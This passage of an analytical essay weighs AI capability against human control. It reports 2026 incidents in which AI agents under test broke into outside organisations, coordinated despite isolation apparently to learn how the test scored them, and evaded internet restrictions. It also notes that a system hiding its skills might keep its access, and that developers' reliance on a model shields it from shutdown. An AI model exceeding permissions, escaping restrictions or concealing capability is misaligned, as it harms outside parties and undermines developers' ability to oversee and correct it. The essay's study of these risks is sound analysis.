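Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face the same difficulty in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* when they express the gap between AI capability and human control as one quantity minus the other. They point out that neither has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand until someone defines a common scale for a particular case. It is more useful to compare different models in the same situation, or the same model in different situations. Incidents during safety tests in 2026 provide some evidence of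 this kind.

### Agents that went beyond their permissions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

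In a separate investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to have a narrow goal, which was to find out how the test scored their work. dprkay also links to a brief OpenAI report on another breach, on 19 July, in which agents under evaluation got into the company's own research infrastructure.

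On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. The earliest case was in April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

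The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied such behaviour in a full simulation. The Next Web reported the results in September. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had the same opportunities in the simulation, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

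A model may attack more often because it is better at attacking or because it tries more often. Astra is slightly more capable than Sol. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 and Sol 162 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. But Sol overstepped more often in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes giving models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

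Both results can be true, because the tests presented different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face attack, and a developer may find it easier to train away a kind of misbehaviour it has already seen. Together, the tests suggest that an agent's skill limits what it could achieve and that training strongly affects whether it tries. The rate from either test would be a poor guide to how Astra behaves elsewhere.

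### What the agents started with

The breaches support part of the conversion argument, which holds that a capable agent can obtain the access it lacks. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face, but they were capable enough to find a way in. In Luuk's terms, they raised their own control, *C*, which agents in his simulations cannot change. The incidents are a reason to doubt that permissions are fixed limits on what an AI system can do.

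However, people had given the agents a hacking task, software tools and enough computing power to run about 1,200 of them at once. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so at least some of the opportunity came from human error. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the agents already had affordances but lacked permission. Acting without permission was a much smaller step than turning a thousand dollars into control of the stock market.

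These cases seem to best fit the view that capability brings influence only in combination with other factors. Without tools or a connection, the models could not have reached anyone, and a model from 2023 could have done little with the same connection. How access was spread also mattered, because if OpenAI's isolation had worked, each agent would have had to succeed without messages from the other 1,199.

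People who stress authority and institutions can still question how much influence the access gave the agents, since it brought them some brute power but no authority over anyone. The breaches also don't show how far an agent could turn brief access into lasting control, because the agents apparently had a much smaller goal and people intervened.

### Who could stop them

The developers' responses are better evidence about power than the breaches alone. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

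The company also controlled what reached the public. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users. OpenAI then abandoned the planned rollout of a successor model over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

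These systems lost access because of their capabilities. Most users couldn't use Astra for hacking because it was skilled at hacking, much as Cleo's aim made her the first target in the three-way duel. People may normally give a more useful system wider permissions, but they can restrict it instead when they come to see one of its skills as a danger. They will do so only if they notice the danger, so a system that hid its skill, or behaved well until after its release, might keep its access.

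A pause also comes too late to prevent whatever led to it. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. During that week, OpenAI had the power to contain the agents but didn't know it needed to.

This power belonged mainly to the developers. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but couldn't halt OpenAI's training. Outside inspectors also depend on the companies' consent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that company policies determine METR's access, although Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic also has its own policy on what to do as AI speeds up its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed that policy's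 threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Developers that are able to stop may not be willing to. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In October, METR nevertheless found that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its previous pace.

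The more a developer relies on its models, the more it would lose by giving them up. On the estimates above, if Anthropic alone stopped using AI in its research, it would lose more than a third of its pace while its rivals carried on. The prospect of that loss would give the models some protection against being switched off, even if they never threatened to strike as the dockers did.

### Simple systems in important places

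Some systems have great influence but very little capability. Suppose a bank's credit score adds points for years in a job, years at one address and bills paid on time, and the bank refuses a mortgage to anyone who scores below 60. A clerk could work out the score on paper. It can't plan or hold a conversation, and METR would have no reason to test its capabilities, but it affects who can buy a house.

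A credit-scoring model's influence on a bank's lending depends on what the bank would do without it. Suppose 200,000 people apply for loans each year, and the bank would otherwise use a rival model that gives the same answer for 95% of them. Using the first model then changes the result for 10,000 people. If the two models always agreed, it would change nothing, even though it appeared to decide every application. Making the model more accurate would help the bank, but it wouldn't increase the number of applications the model is used to assess.

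A ranking program that shows the newest posts first needs hardly any skill, since it only sorts them by time. On a site with a hundred million users, it still determines which posts most people see, because few scroll far. If the company sorted posts by predicted clicks instead, different writers would find an audience.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the law should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants, approve or reject loans, and decide what information people see. They say such systems have become centres of power in their own right because of their place in society and their effects on it, whether or not the systems have minds.

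This goes too far for the bank's score, which has no aims and so no effective agency. The bank holds the power to refuse loans, and it can change the cut-off or replace the score whenever it likes. Sienicki and Sienicki seem right in their more modest claim that limited systems can be hard to control when people use them at large scale or connect them to important decisions.

Replacing a score gets harder when many institutions rely on it. An applicant refused by one bank can try another, unless every bank buys its scores from the same agency. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The ruling depended on how much lenders relied on the score, not on how sophisticated the scoring was.

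Positions like these also give a capable system influence from the start. If a bank replaced its score with an agent that could question applicants, check their documents and argue with the loan officer, the agent would have influence over 200,000 applications on its first day, without having to break into anything or persuade anyone to get it.
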